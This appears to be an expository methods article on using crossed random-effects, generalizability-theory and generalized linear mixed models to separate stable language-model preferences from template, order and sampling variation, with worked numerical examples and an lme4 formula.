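# Variance-components and mixed-effects models for language model preference data

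## What a preference score is and why it varies

Variance-components and mixed-effects models are statistical models that divide the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Psychologists and educational testers use them to work out how much of the variation in test scores comes from differences between people and how much comes from the test form, examiner or day. Some researchers now use them to study large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular the answers LLMs give when asked what they prefer.

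Companies and safety researchers already rely on such answers. Hung (2026) points out in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has promised to question each model about its retirement before withdrawing it and to publish the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in *Utility Engineering* for safety reasons, because the more AI systems act on their own, the more the danger depends on what they are inclined to do. Nobody can observe a model's preferences directly, so a study collects the model's answers to many prompts and summarizes them as a preference score.

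### From answers to a score

The most common way to elicit a preference is a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and put them to 23 models in pairs. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1, which means the model picks each next word at random according to its computed probabilities. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and asked again. The share of answers that favor one outcome is its choice rate against the other.

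A choice rate describes one pair. To get a score for every item, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an item's utility varies a little from one comparison to the next. For item x it follows a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and the model picks whichever item happens to come out higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

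Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. If both variances are 1 and x's mean is 1 higher, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or about 0.76, so x wins roughly three times in four. Fitting the model means finding the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the choices across all pairs, and an item's fitted μ is its Thurstonian utility. Utilities enter the formula only as differences, so adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik et al., 2026) fitted separate utilities for five deployment contexts and therefore set the outcome "no change" to zero in each, to give the five sets a shared reference point.

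Other formats yield other kinds of score. In a rating question, the model sees one item at a time and gives it a number, and the score is usually the average. In a trade-off question, the model says how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another. Hung used that format and a less direct one called the intensity ramp. In the ramp, the model has to collect points, but one option has a stated downside, and the score is the level of that downside at which the model stops taking the points. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added two answers that a forced choice doesn't allow: "the options are equal" and "it depends". Published studies that use different formats disagree about how coherent model preferences are, but they also differ in their models and items.

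### The same choice, asked again

In one of the forced choices in *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whether option A was the money or the car. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They concluded that answering "A" in both orders is how the model expresses indifference when it must choose, and that averaging over the two orders correctly turns these answers into a choice rate of 0.5. Across many models, utilities fitted to order-averaged answers also predicted held-out choices better.

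That reading fits the car, but it does not fit every 0.5. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports results from 18 value dilemmas. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" on all 20 draws in each order, which averages to a choice rate of exactly 0.50. The share of dilemmas on which Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders was 0.61 through a subscription client, 0.39 through the plain programming interface and 0.22 with reasoning switched on. If the fixed letter had always meant indifference, this share should not have fallen so much when the setup changed. A choice rate near 0.5 may therefore come from a balanced preference or from answers that ignore the content, and telling the two apart requires splitting the answers by order.

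The template, meaning the wording around the items, also affects the score. Mazeika and colleagues compared questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" and found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across them. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had an LLM paraphrase one question into 50 templates. They ran 200 pairs of baby names through every template in both orders, for a total of 20,000 comparisons, then did the same for numbers and invented city names. All 21 preferences they examined template by template, such as a liking for names that start with a vowel, varied more across templates than sampling noise would allow. The two findings are compatible because a correlation over many items can stay high while the choice rate for a particular pair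 changes considerably.

The experimenter can also put "You are Joe Biden" in front of the question. With such personas, Mazeika and colleagues found that correlations between the utilities of simulated politicians ranged from 0.13 (Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump) to 0.98 (Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez). Milder personas are also used as routine prompt variation. For example, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), the model has to choose the funnier of two jokes, and some of the prompts begin with the statement that it is a professional comedian.

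Translation seemed to have little effect when the same team put their questions to GPT-4o in seven languages, since the utilities again correlated strongly. But when Won and colleagues posed their dilemmas to Opus in Korean and English, the model reasoned before answering on 150 of 717 draws in Korean and 562 of 720 in English. They do not attribute this difference to language alone, because translation also changes the length of the prompt.

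Finally, a score can vary even when the experimenter changes nothing and asks again. If the true choice rate is 0.5, a rate based on ten answers has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.16, and one based on 40 answers has a standard error of about 0.08. Some studies try to remove this noise. Mahajan and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word, and interpreted the stable results as genuine propensities of the model. But identical runs can agree even when the preference is weak, because under greedy decoding a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.51 answers exactly like one that gives it 0.99. Some randomness can also remain. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that parallel hardware leaves some even at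 temperature zero.

### Variance, facets and designs

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Variances are convenient because, unlike standard deviations, they add when the sources of variation are independent. If templates contribute a standard deviation of 0.10 and sampling contributes 0.05, the variances are 0.01 and 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.0125.

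A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the template, the option order or the language. A replicate is a repeated sample from the same model with the same prompt, so any difference between replicates is due to chance.

In a crossed design, every level of one factor is combined with every level of another. Hung crossed 15 items, eight models and five elicitation formats, for 600 combinations with five replicates in each. The replicates are nested because the third replicate in one combination has no connection to the third in any other. Unplanned nesting is a problem because it can confound two factors. Won and colleagues first reached each developer's models through the software client typical for that developer, so clients were nested within developers and the effects of the two could not be separated. Moving only Opus to the plain programming interface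 shifted its choice rates by 0.31 on average and reversed its preferred side on four of the 18 dilemmas.

Whether an effect is fixed or random depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. The observed levels of a random effect stand for a wider population of levels, while conclusions about a fixed effect cover only the levels in the study. A mixed-effects model contains both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random because the target is every item and wording that might have been used, and treats language models as fixed because researchers pick them on purpose. Hung treats the language models as random too. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the conclusion is meant to cover only the language models studied or a wider population of them.

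### The fixed-effect fallacy

Treating a random effect as fixed produces a well-known error, which Clark (1973) called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment about it that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark later took up. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks a handful of each at random, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result would hold up with any number of new participants as long as the word lists stayed the same, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

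In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at ten times the intended rate or more, so a test that should err one time in twenty would err about half the time. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that social psychologists had largely ignored the problem, and proposed mixed models in which participants and stimuli are crossed random effects. Sampling more people does not solve the problem. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, raised this objection to a study that used only ten Black- or White-sounding names to email more than 250,000 people.

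LLM studies easily end up in the same position, because drawing another thousand samples is easier than writing another template. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in a list of 15 words. It was right 61.2% of the time with one wording and 88.6% with another, over 500 trials each. The textbook margin of error for the first figure is about four percentage points, and they stress that such a margin is only a lower bound when other sources of variation exist. Haase and colleagues see a similar mistake in studies that treat a single output as typical of a prompt. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 models on a benchmark whose creators had reported that LLMs did worse on school math problems once the names and numbers changed. With a random effect for each underlying problem, the change in performance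 was significant for only eight of the models. These studies measured performance rather than preference, but the argument applies to both because it doesn't depend on there being a right answer.

A fair objection is that researchers choose or write their stimuli and do not draw them at random from a population. Writers on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, complain that work on stimulus sampling has mostly passed over how to choose stimuli, and they give priority to whether the stimuli have their effect for the hypothesized reason. The same complaint applies to templates. The 50 wordings in *Bouba Beats Kiki* were all derived from one seed question, and one that asked which item the model "would put first" mostly brought out alphabetical or numerical order. Messing meets part of the objection by admitting only wordings that measure the same thing, with the task, the inserted content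 and the answer format held constant. This makes the population of templates narrower and clearer, but the sample is still not random.

### One template, a thousand samples

Suppose a study puts one pair of items to a model 1,000 times with a single template and finds a choice rate of about 0.5. The usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.53. For a claim about this exact prompt, that is correct.

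Now suppose the claim is about the model's preference however one words the question, and that the true choice rate differs between templates with a standard deviation of 0.10. The study has drawn one template from that spread, so the template's variance joins the sampling variance:

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + \frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.101$$

The interval now runs from about 0.30 to 0.70. A million samples would only reduce the standard error to 0.100, because the first term does not depend on the number of samples. Spreading the original 1,000 samples evenly over 20 templates would reduce it to about 0.027.

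Messing found the same pattern in simulations of LLM evaluations: as the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around an estimate that still included error from the particular prompt and judge model. The 0.10 used here is an assumption, and the real figure can be much smaller. In the safety benchmark that Messing analyzed, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. Researchers who use only one template can't tell whether the figure is large or small in their study, because they need at least two to estimate how much templates differ.

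### Generalizability theory

Psychological measurement had a framework for this problem, generalizability theory, before Clark's paper appeared. Most researchers date the theory to a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, though according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), the work behind it was done mainly in the 1960s. Classical test theory had split a score into a true part and a single error term. Generalizability theory separates that error by source, because the test form, the occasion and the tester can each introduce error (Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*).

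Generalizability theory starts from the premise that an observed score, in the words of the monograph, "is only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". The ideal score would be the person's average over every acceptable form, occasion and tester, which the theory calls the universe score. In *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam defined the theory's concern as how adequately one can infer the universe score from a set of observations. For a language model, the counterpart would be an item's average score over all acceptable templates, option orders and replicates.

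In one application of the method that Shavelson and Webb describe, two interviewers each interviewed the same 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had an estimated variance of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer, meaning that the differences found between survivors depended on who interviewed them, had a variance of 1.82. The interaction between survivor and rater had a variance of only 0.27. With one interviewer and one rater, the generalizability coefficient, here the share of variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between survivors, was 0.33. With two of each, it was 0.56. Because the interaction with interviewer was so much larger than the interaction with rater, adding a third interviewer would improve the measurement far more than adding a third rater.

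## The crossed random-effects model, term by term

The study of disaster survivors was designed to produce one anxiety score per person. A preference study is usually designed to produce a profile for each language model, a set of scores showing how much that model favors each item. The statistical model therefore needs terms for language models, items and templates, and for their interactions.

### The eight terms

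Suppose several language models rate the same items under the same templates, several times per template. Let $y_{mitr}$ be the score that model m gives item i under template t on replicate r. The crossed random-effects model writes this score as a sum:

$$y_{mitr} = \mu + M_m + I_i + T_t + (MI)_{mi} + (MT)_{mt} + (IT)_{it} + (MIT)_{mit} + e_{mitr}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, and every other term is a deviation that averages zero. A group of letters such as MI names a single term, not a product. The model assumes that the terms are independent, so the variance of a score is the sum of eight variance components, from $\sigma^2_M$ to $\sigma^2_e$.

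| Term | Meaning in preference data |
|---|---|
| Item (I) | Consensus: all models favor this item more, or less, than other items |
| Model (M) | General response bias: this model scores everything higher or lower |
| Template (T) | This wording raises or lowers every score |
| Model-by-item (MI) | A stable preference specific to this model, present under all templates |
| Model-by-template (MT) | This wording raises or lowers all of one model's scores |
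| Item-by-template (IT) | This wording favors one item, whichever model answers |
| Model-by-item-by-template (MIT) | This model favors the item only under this wording |
| Residual (e) | The same model answers the same prompt differently the next time |

Suppose the mean rating is 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Free time scores 1.0 above the mean across all models, and one model rates everything 0.5 lower than average, so the predicted rating for that model on free time is 4.5. If it gives 5.2 on average over many templates, the extra 0.7 is its model-by-item effect. If it gives 5.2 under one template and about 4.5 under all the others, the extra 0.7 is part of the three-way interaction, and a researcher who reports it as the model's preference has to name the template too.

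Research on human taste uses the same split. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who followed their own taste, the interaction between judge and artwork, which the researchers call private taste, had a variance of 1.342, while the artworks themselves, or shared taste, had a variance of 0.460. For faces, the variances were 0.677 for private taste and 1.179 for shared taste. Private taste made up 74% of the combined variance for artworks and 36% for faces. The second session was essential because a single rating per picture can't distinguish lasting private taste from a momentary preference.

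The model effect is hard to interpret as "response bias" because a model that rates everything highly may favor everything, or it may just use high numbers. Leder and colleagues had the same difficulty with people, so they also calculated the private share with the judge effect included, which raised it to 79% for artworks and 44% for faces. Some preference scores have no model effect. Thurstonian utilities have an arbitrary zero point, and Hung standardized the scores within each combination of model and elicitation format, which forces the model component to zero.

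The model effect also absorbs only a constant bias. If one model's ratings run from 3 to 5 while the others' run from 2 to 6, it rates the best item a point lower than they do and the worst item a point higher, even if it puts the items in exactly the same order. The equation counts both gaps as model-by-item effects. Standardizing each model's scores first removes the problem, but it also removes any real difference in how strong the models' preferences are.

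### Personas and languages as further factors

A study that also varies the persona and the language has a main effect for each, plus their interactions with all the other factors. With $k$ crossed factors there are $2^k - 1$ effects besides the residual, so three factors give seven effects and five give 31. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses the people rated with four other factors, including the rating model, the template and the format. It has only one observation per cell, so it can't separate the five-way interaction from the residual.

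A persona's main effect only raises or lowers all scores, so the interactions matter more for preferences. The item-by-persona term captures how a persona reorders the items in every model, and the model-by-item-by-persona term captures reordering specific to particular models.

To estimate any of these terms, a study must also vary the wording within each persona. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used two language models to rewrite complaints in the voices of different personas, and recorded the probability that a decision system called Jev assigned to a monetary remedy. Jev's outputs for two paraphrases of the same complaint were an average distance of 0.091 apart when the persona was the same and 0.092 apart when the personas differed. With only one paraphrase per persona, the researchers would have attributed all of the 0.092 distance to the personas. They used the two sets of rewrites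 to look for persona effects that appeared in both. The main effect of persona accounted for 0.04% of the variance within complaints, and persona effects specific to a complaint accounted for 1.5%.

Many analyses leave out the interactions. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave LLMs situational judgment tests, which ask what to do in a described situation, and attributed about 39% of the variance to the scenario and 3.7% to the persona. It had no persona-by-scenario term, so any variation from a persona changing the answers to some scenarios but not others went into the residual. The paper therefore treats 3.7% as a lower bound. Żatuchin's *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fitted only main effects to the sentiment of 12,933 LLM answers about 20 brands in eight languages. The residual was 69% of the variance, and Żatuchin warns against reading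 it as noise between repeats. A preference study aims to measure the preferences specific to each model, which appear in the model-by-item interaction, and an analysis with only main effects would count them as noise.

### Fixed or random

In the crossed model, an interaction is random if any of its factors is random. If language models and items are both fixed, the model-by-item effects are fixed numbers, one for each model-item pair in the study, and the error around each number comes from the random templates.

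Preference researchers often care about the specific items in a study, such as shutdown or memory loss, and would not accept other outcomes as substitutes. Fixed items suit that purpose. A claim such as "language models differ in what they value" needs random items, because it is about more than the items in the study. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider set of questions they represent. The two need different methods to estimate uncertainty correctly.

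Templates are nearly always better treated as random, but the result can depend heavily on which wordings the population includes. Messing tested five wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Messing excluded it because it broke his rule that all wordings must share an answer format. Among the other four, the terms involving wording contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including the fifth and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

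A random effect also assumes that its levels resemble draws from a single normal distribution. In Żatuchin's data, language accounted for 26.5% of the variance with all eight languages included and 5.1% without English. Dropping any one of the other languages instead gave between 26.8% and 28.0%. The classifier that scored the answers marked 36% of the English ones as negative and under 1% of the rest. Most of the language variance therefore comes from the contrast between English and the other languages, and estimating that contrast directly as a fixed effect would be more informative than reporting a single variance across languages.

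A study needs many language models before it can treat them as random. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests about 20 or more for stable variance estimates, and advises researchers with fewer than five to describe the models they tested and not generalize beyond them. Few preference studies have 20 models, and those they have are often related, because they share a developer or one was trained from another. Treating the models as fixed avoids this problem, but averaging over more templates or replicates then can't reduce the differences between models. Messing therefore recommends reporting how much the result changes with the choice of model.

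### Mean squares: a worked example

If every combination of model, item and template has the same number of replicates, the design is balanced and simple arithmetic gives the variance components. For example, a study with 5 templates and 3 replicates of each combination yields 15 scores for each model on each item.

The mean square for the model-by-item interaction starts from the average of those 15 scores. Subtract what the model's overall average and the item's overall average together predict, calculate the variance of what remains, and multiply it by 15. What remains contains the whole model-by-item component. It also contains a fifth of the three-way component, because the average runs over five templates, and a fifteenth of the residual. Multiplying by 15 gives the first line below, and similar reasoning gives the other two:

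$$\begin{aligned}
E(MS_{MI}) &= 15\,\sigma^2_{MI} + 3\,\sigma^2_{MIT} + \sigma^2_e \\
E(MS_{MIT}) &= 3\,\sigma^2_{MIT} + \sigma^2_e \\
E(MS_e) &= \sigma^2_e
\end{aligned}$$

These are expected mean squares, the values that the mean squares would take on average over many repetitions of the study. To estimate the components, set them equal to the mean squares observed and solve from the bottom up. Suppose the observed values are 1.80 for model-by-item, 0.90 for the three-way interaction and 0.30 for the residual. Then

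$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\sigma^2_e &= 0.30 \\
\hat\sigma^2_{MIT} &= \frac{0.90-0.30}{3} = 0.20 \\
\hat\sigma^2_{MI} &= \frac{1.80-0.90}{15} = 0.06
\end{aligned}$$

The model-by-item component is the smallest, but its mean square is the largest, mainly because it multiplies the component by 15 and includes the other two sources of variance. Comparing raw mean squares would therefore be misleading about which components matter. Estimating a component by subtracting mean squares can also give a negative value when the component is small, although a true variance is never negative.

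In this example, the preferences that depend on the wording have more than three times the variance of the preferences that don't.

### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient for a model's profile is the share of its observed variance that comes from the stable part. The observed profile is the model's average deviation on each item, and its variance is the sum of the stable component and the two sources of error, each divided by the number of conditions in the average:

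$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{\sigma^2_{MI} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MIT}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_r}} = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02} = 0.50$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of templates and $n_r$ is the number of replicates per template. Hung uses the same formula, with elicitation formats in place of templates. A coefficient of 0.50 means that half the variance in the measured profiles would persist under new templates and replicates. Equivalently, if a second team ran the same models and items with five templates of its own, its profiles should correlate at about 0.50 with the first team's.

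Treating the templates as fixed would raise the coefficient from 0.50 to (0.06 + 0.04) / 0.12, or 0.83. The claim would then cover only the average over these five wordings, and the three-way variance that remains in that average, 0.04, would count as part of the preference. Both figures are correct and come from the same data, but a paper that reports 0.83 without mentioning that its templates are fixed will look far more reliable than one that reports 0.50.

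The coefficient also covers less than its name may suggest. It concerns what sets a model apart from other models, not the model's whole ranking of the items. If all models prefer free time to criticism, that agreement is in the item effect, which the formula leaves out. For the reliability of one model's own ranking, the item component joins the stable part and the item-by-template component joins the error. Suppose these two components are 0.50 and 0.10. The coefficient for the ranking is then

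$$\frac{0.50+0.06}{0.50+0.06+\dfrac{0.10+0.20}{5}+\dfrac{0.30}{15}} = 0.88$$

So a study can measure well what a model prefers while measuring poorly how its preferences differ from those of other models.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* makes a similar distinction for patients. Its relative coefficient excludes effects that shift all patients' scores together, so it suits ranking patients. Its absolute coefficient includes those shifts as error, since they would matter if a fixed score decided who gets treatment.

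### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian fitting

The mean-squares method needs a balanced design, so Hung, who had some missing answers, could apply it to only five of the eight models. Most researchers now use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which can handle unequal numbers of answers. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates are the component values that make the observed scores most probable. They tend to be too low because the method treats the estimated averages as the true ones. REML corrects for this by using only the variation left after removing the fixed effects, much as the usual sample variance divides by n − 1 instead of n. In balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as mean squares if none of them is negative. Leder and colleagues ran both methods on their taste data and got nearly identical components.

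The most common software for REML is lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The full equation looks like this:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|item) + (1|template)
     + (1|model:item) + (1|model:template) + (1|item:template)
     + (1|model:item:template), data = d)
```

The first 1 stands for the overall mean, each bracketed term specifies one variance component, and lme4 adds the residual automatically. Replacing `(1|model)` with `model` treats the language models as fixed effects. Lin's minimal example formula has random effects only for items and sessions (separate conversations with the model), and a fixed effect for the experimental condition. This is enough to test whether a condition changes the average score, but it can't show whether models differ in their preferences.

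Dropping the last bracket because three-way interactions are hard to think about would be a serious mistake in the worked example. With, say, 8 models and 15 items, lme4 would merge the three-way interaction and the replicate noise into one residual of about 0.45. The estimate for the model-by-item component would then be (1.80 − 0.45) / 15, or 0.09 instead of 0.06, so the stable preferences would look 50% larger than they are. Messing names only two-way interactions but avoids this problem by adding an error term for each cell, which separates the higher-order interactions from the replicate noise.

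Bayesian fitting uses the same equation and adds a prior for each component, a distribution that expresses which values are plausible before seeing the data. It produces a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is afterwards. The posterior makes it easy to calculate the uncertainty in quantities that depend on several components, such as the generalizability coefficient. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) draws many sets of components from the posterior, calculates the coefficient for each set, and reports the range as a credible interval. The paper treats three kinds of prompt, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as a sample of the strategies people commonly use. Three kinds of prompt provide very little information about the variance between strategies, so the prior can strongly influence the result. A researcher with so few levels should refit the model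 with a different prior to check whether the conclusion changes.

### Partial pooling

Besides the variance components, a mixed model estimates the individual effects, such as how much more one model favors free time than the consensus predicts. It does this by partial pooling, which moves each observed deviation toward zero by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. This is a compromise between taking the deviation at face value, which would treat noise as preference, and assuming that all models share the consensus, which would ignore real differences.

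In the balanced example, the estimated deviation is approximately the observed deviation multiplied by the generalizability coefficient. If a model's average for free time is 0.40 above what its model effect and the item effect predict, the estimate is about 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20. Adding templates raises the coefficient, so the estimate shrinks less toward zero. In unbalanced data, the estimate for an item shrinks more for a model that refused half the questions about that item than for a model that answered them all.

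The correction helps most when a researcher searches a large table for the most striking preferences. The biggest deviations out of hundreds usually combine a real difference with chance error in the same direction, so they tend to shrink in a repeat study. Partial pooling shrinks them in advance. The drawback is that it also pulls the estimates for a model that really is unusual toward the consensus. Statisticians call the partially pooled estimates best linear unbiased predictions, or BLUPs.

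### Ten models and 100,000 words

The largest published application of this kind of model to differences between LLMs analyzes word ratings rather than outcomes. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open-weight LLMs rate 107,083 words on 14 scales from psychology, such as how concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each LLM rated each word five times on each scale at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they fitted a crossed model in lme4 with terms for the word, the LLM, the word-by-LLM interaction and the residual.

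On average, the consensus about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction, called idiosyncrasy, for 16.9%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) to 34.0% for gender association. The models therefore agreed most closely on valence, which is probably the scale closest to a preference. This is only suggestive evidence about preferences, since judging "holiday" to be a positive word is not the same as wanting a holiday.

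To test whether noise alone could produce an interaction in a design like this, they simulated 100 datasets per scale with the same consensus, bias and residual but no interaction, and fitted the full model to each. The spurious idiosyncrasy never reached 0.033% of the variance, so with this much data, chance is not a plausible explanation for the interaction.

They also tested whether a model's deviations on one scale are related to its deviations on others. For each model, they used the BLUPs for each word on 13 scales to predict that model's BLUPs on the fourteenth, and tested the predictions on held-out words. They then predicted the same values from the other models' BLUPs. If a model's deviations were unrelated across scales, its own BLUPs should have predicted no better than those of other models. Instead, they explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance, depending on the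 model. For raw ratings, which include the consensus, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49.

These results are good evidence that the ten models differ in more than their average ratings. They don't show that the differences would hold under different wording, because the study used one fixed template per scale (valence combined two questions, on positivity and negativity). With only one template, every template term merges with the term it modifies, so item-by-template variance counts as consensus and model-by-item-by-template variance counts as idiosyncrasy. In the worked example, a study with one template would give an idiosyncrasy component of 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26, of which less than a quarter is stable across wordings.

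This could have happened with the arousal scale. Its prompt ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, the reverse of the usual direction, and the scale had the second-highest idiosyncrasy, 22.6%. If a model sometimes reversed the direction for certain words, it would produce this kind of word-specific deviation. A second template with the scale the other way around would reveal the error. Differences in how much of a scale the models use could also inflate the interaction. Kriegmair and Wulff list extreme responding among the response styles they want to exclude, but their bias term removes only constant shifts.

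The cross-scale test answers part of this objection. Each scale had its own prompt, so a quirk that carries over from one scale to another can't come entirely from the wording of one question. But most of the prompts open by telling the model it is participating in a psychology experiment, and all of them require a bare number, so a reaction to those shared features would carry over too. The ratios also compare one set of predictions with another, so they don't measure the share of idiosyncrasy that persists. Estimating that share would take a second and preferably a third template for each scale, even if that meant rating far fewer words.

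## Models for choices, ratings and paired comparisons

The crossed model of the previous section suits scores that can take any value and have constant residual variance, but few raw answers meet these conditions. A yes-or-no answer is coded 0 or 1, and if the probability of a 1 is p, its sampling variance is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.50 to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Ratings from 1 to 7 are ordered, but moving from 6 to 7 may take a much larger change in preference than moving from 3 to 4. A forced choice between two items depends on both, so it isn't a score for either. Generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) handle such data by keeping the sum of effects and adding a link function, which converts between the unlimited scale of that sum and probabilities.

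### Yes-or-no choices

Suppose a study asks several language models whether they would accept each of a set of tasks. In the logistic mixed model, the effects add up on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{p_{mit}}{1-p_{mit}} = \mu + M_m + I_i + T_t + (MI)_{mi} + (MT)_{mt} + (IT)_{it} + (MIT)_{mit}$$

Here $p_{mit}$ is the probability that model m accepts item i under template t, and a logit is one unit of log-odds. The equation has no residual term because the probability already describes how answers vary between replicates.

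A template that adds 0.5 logits raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97. A linear analysis of acceptance rates would therefore show an item-by-template interaction, even though the template effect is the same for every item on the log-odds scale. Some interactions in published choice rates may come from the scale and not from the language models.

Variance shares require a residual variance, and the usual way to get one is to assume a latent score behind each answer. The language model accepts if this score, the sum of the effects plus a random term, exceeds zero. In the logistic model, the random term has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. This value follows from the choice of the logistic curve, not from the data, and it sets the scale for all the other effects and variances.

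Suppose templates shift the log-odds of acceptance with a standard deviation of 1 and nothing else varies. On the latent scale, their share of the variance is 1 / (1 + 3.29), or 23%, whatever the average log-odds. On the probability scale, their share is the variance of the acceptance probabilities divided by the variance of the 0-or-1 answers. This is about 17% when the average log-odds is 0, but only about 7% when the average is 3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.95. The latent share is better for comparing the strength of different influences, while the probability share better reflects how much the answers themselves change. Readers cannot compare a reported share with those in other papers unless they know which scale it uses.

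Dividing 3.29 by the number of replicates in the generalizability coefficient understates the error variance, especially for lopsided choices. With ten replicates it gives 0.33, but the sampling variance of log-odds estimated from n answers is roughly 1 / (n p(1 − p)), which for ten answers is 0.40 at p = 0.50 and 2.1 at p = 0.95. If a study has only one answer per cell, as under greedy decoding, the 3.29 no longer represents sampling noise alone, because the three-way interaction merges with it.

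The statistical model can reveal differences that an average hides. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of LLMs scored about 83%. The LLMs were more consistent across attempts on questions about small tables than on questions about logical validity, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Similarly, a language model with an acceptance rate of 0.50 may always accept the same half of the tasks, or it may accept each task on half of its attempts.

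### Ordered ratings

The cumulative-link model treats a rating as a latent score that thresholds cut into categories:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y_{mitr}\le j)}{\Pr(y_{mitr}>j)} = \tau_{mj} - \eta_{mit}$$

Here $\eta_{mit}$ is the same sum of effects as in the logistic model, and $\tau_{mj}$ is model m's threshold between rating j and the next rating up. The analysis estimates the distances between thresholds from the data, so it doesn't have to assume that they are equal.

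In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this kind to simulated grades on a ten-point scale. The gaps between neighboring thresholds ranged from 0.62 to 1.82 latent units, so an improvement that would raise a grade near the top of the scale could leave a grade in the middle unchanged. In another simulation, a standard coefficient of agreement between human and LLM graders fell below zero. Removing each grader's average shift raised the coefficient substantially, because the graders differed mostly in how generous they were, not in which answers they preferred.

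In those simulations, all graders share one set of thresholds, which allows for generous and strict graders but not for graders who use different amounts of the scale. Suppose two language models have identical preferences, with a latent score of 2 for free time and −2 for criticism, and rate both on a five-point scale. The first has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so it often uses the end points. The second has thresholds at −4, −1.5, 1.5 and 4, so it rarely does. Their average ratings would be:

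| | Free time | Criticism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language model | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Second language model | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

A linear analysis would count the difference between the two rows as a model-by-item effect, whereas a cumulative-link model with separate thresholds for each language model would correctly find no such effect.

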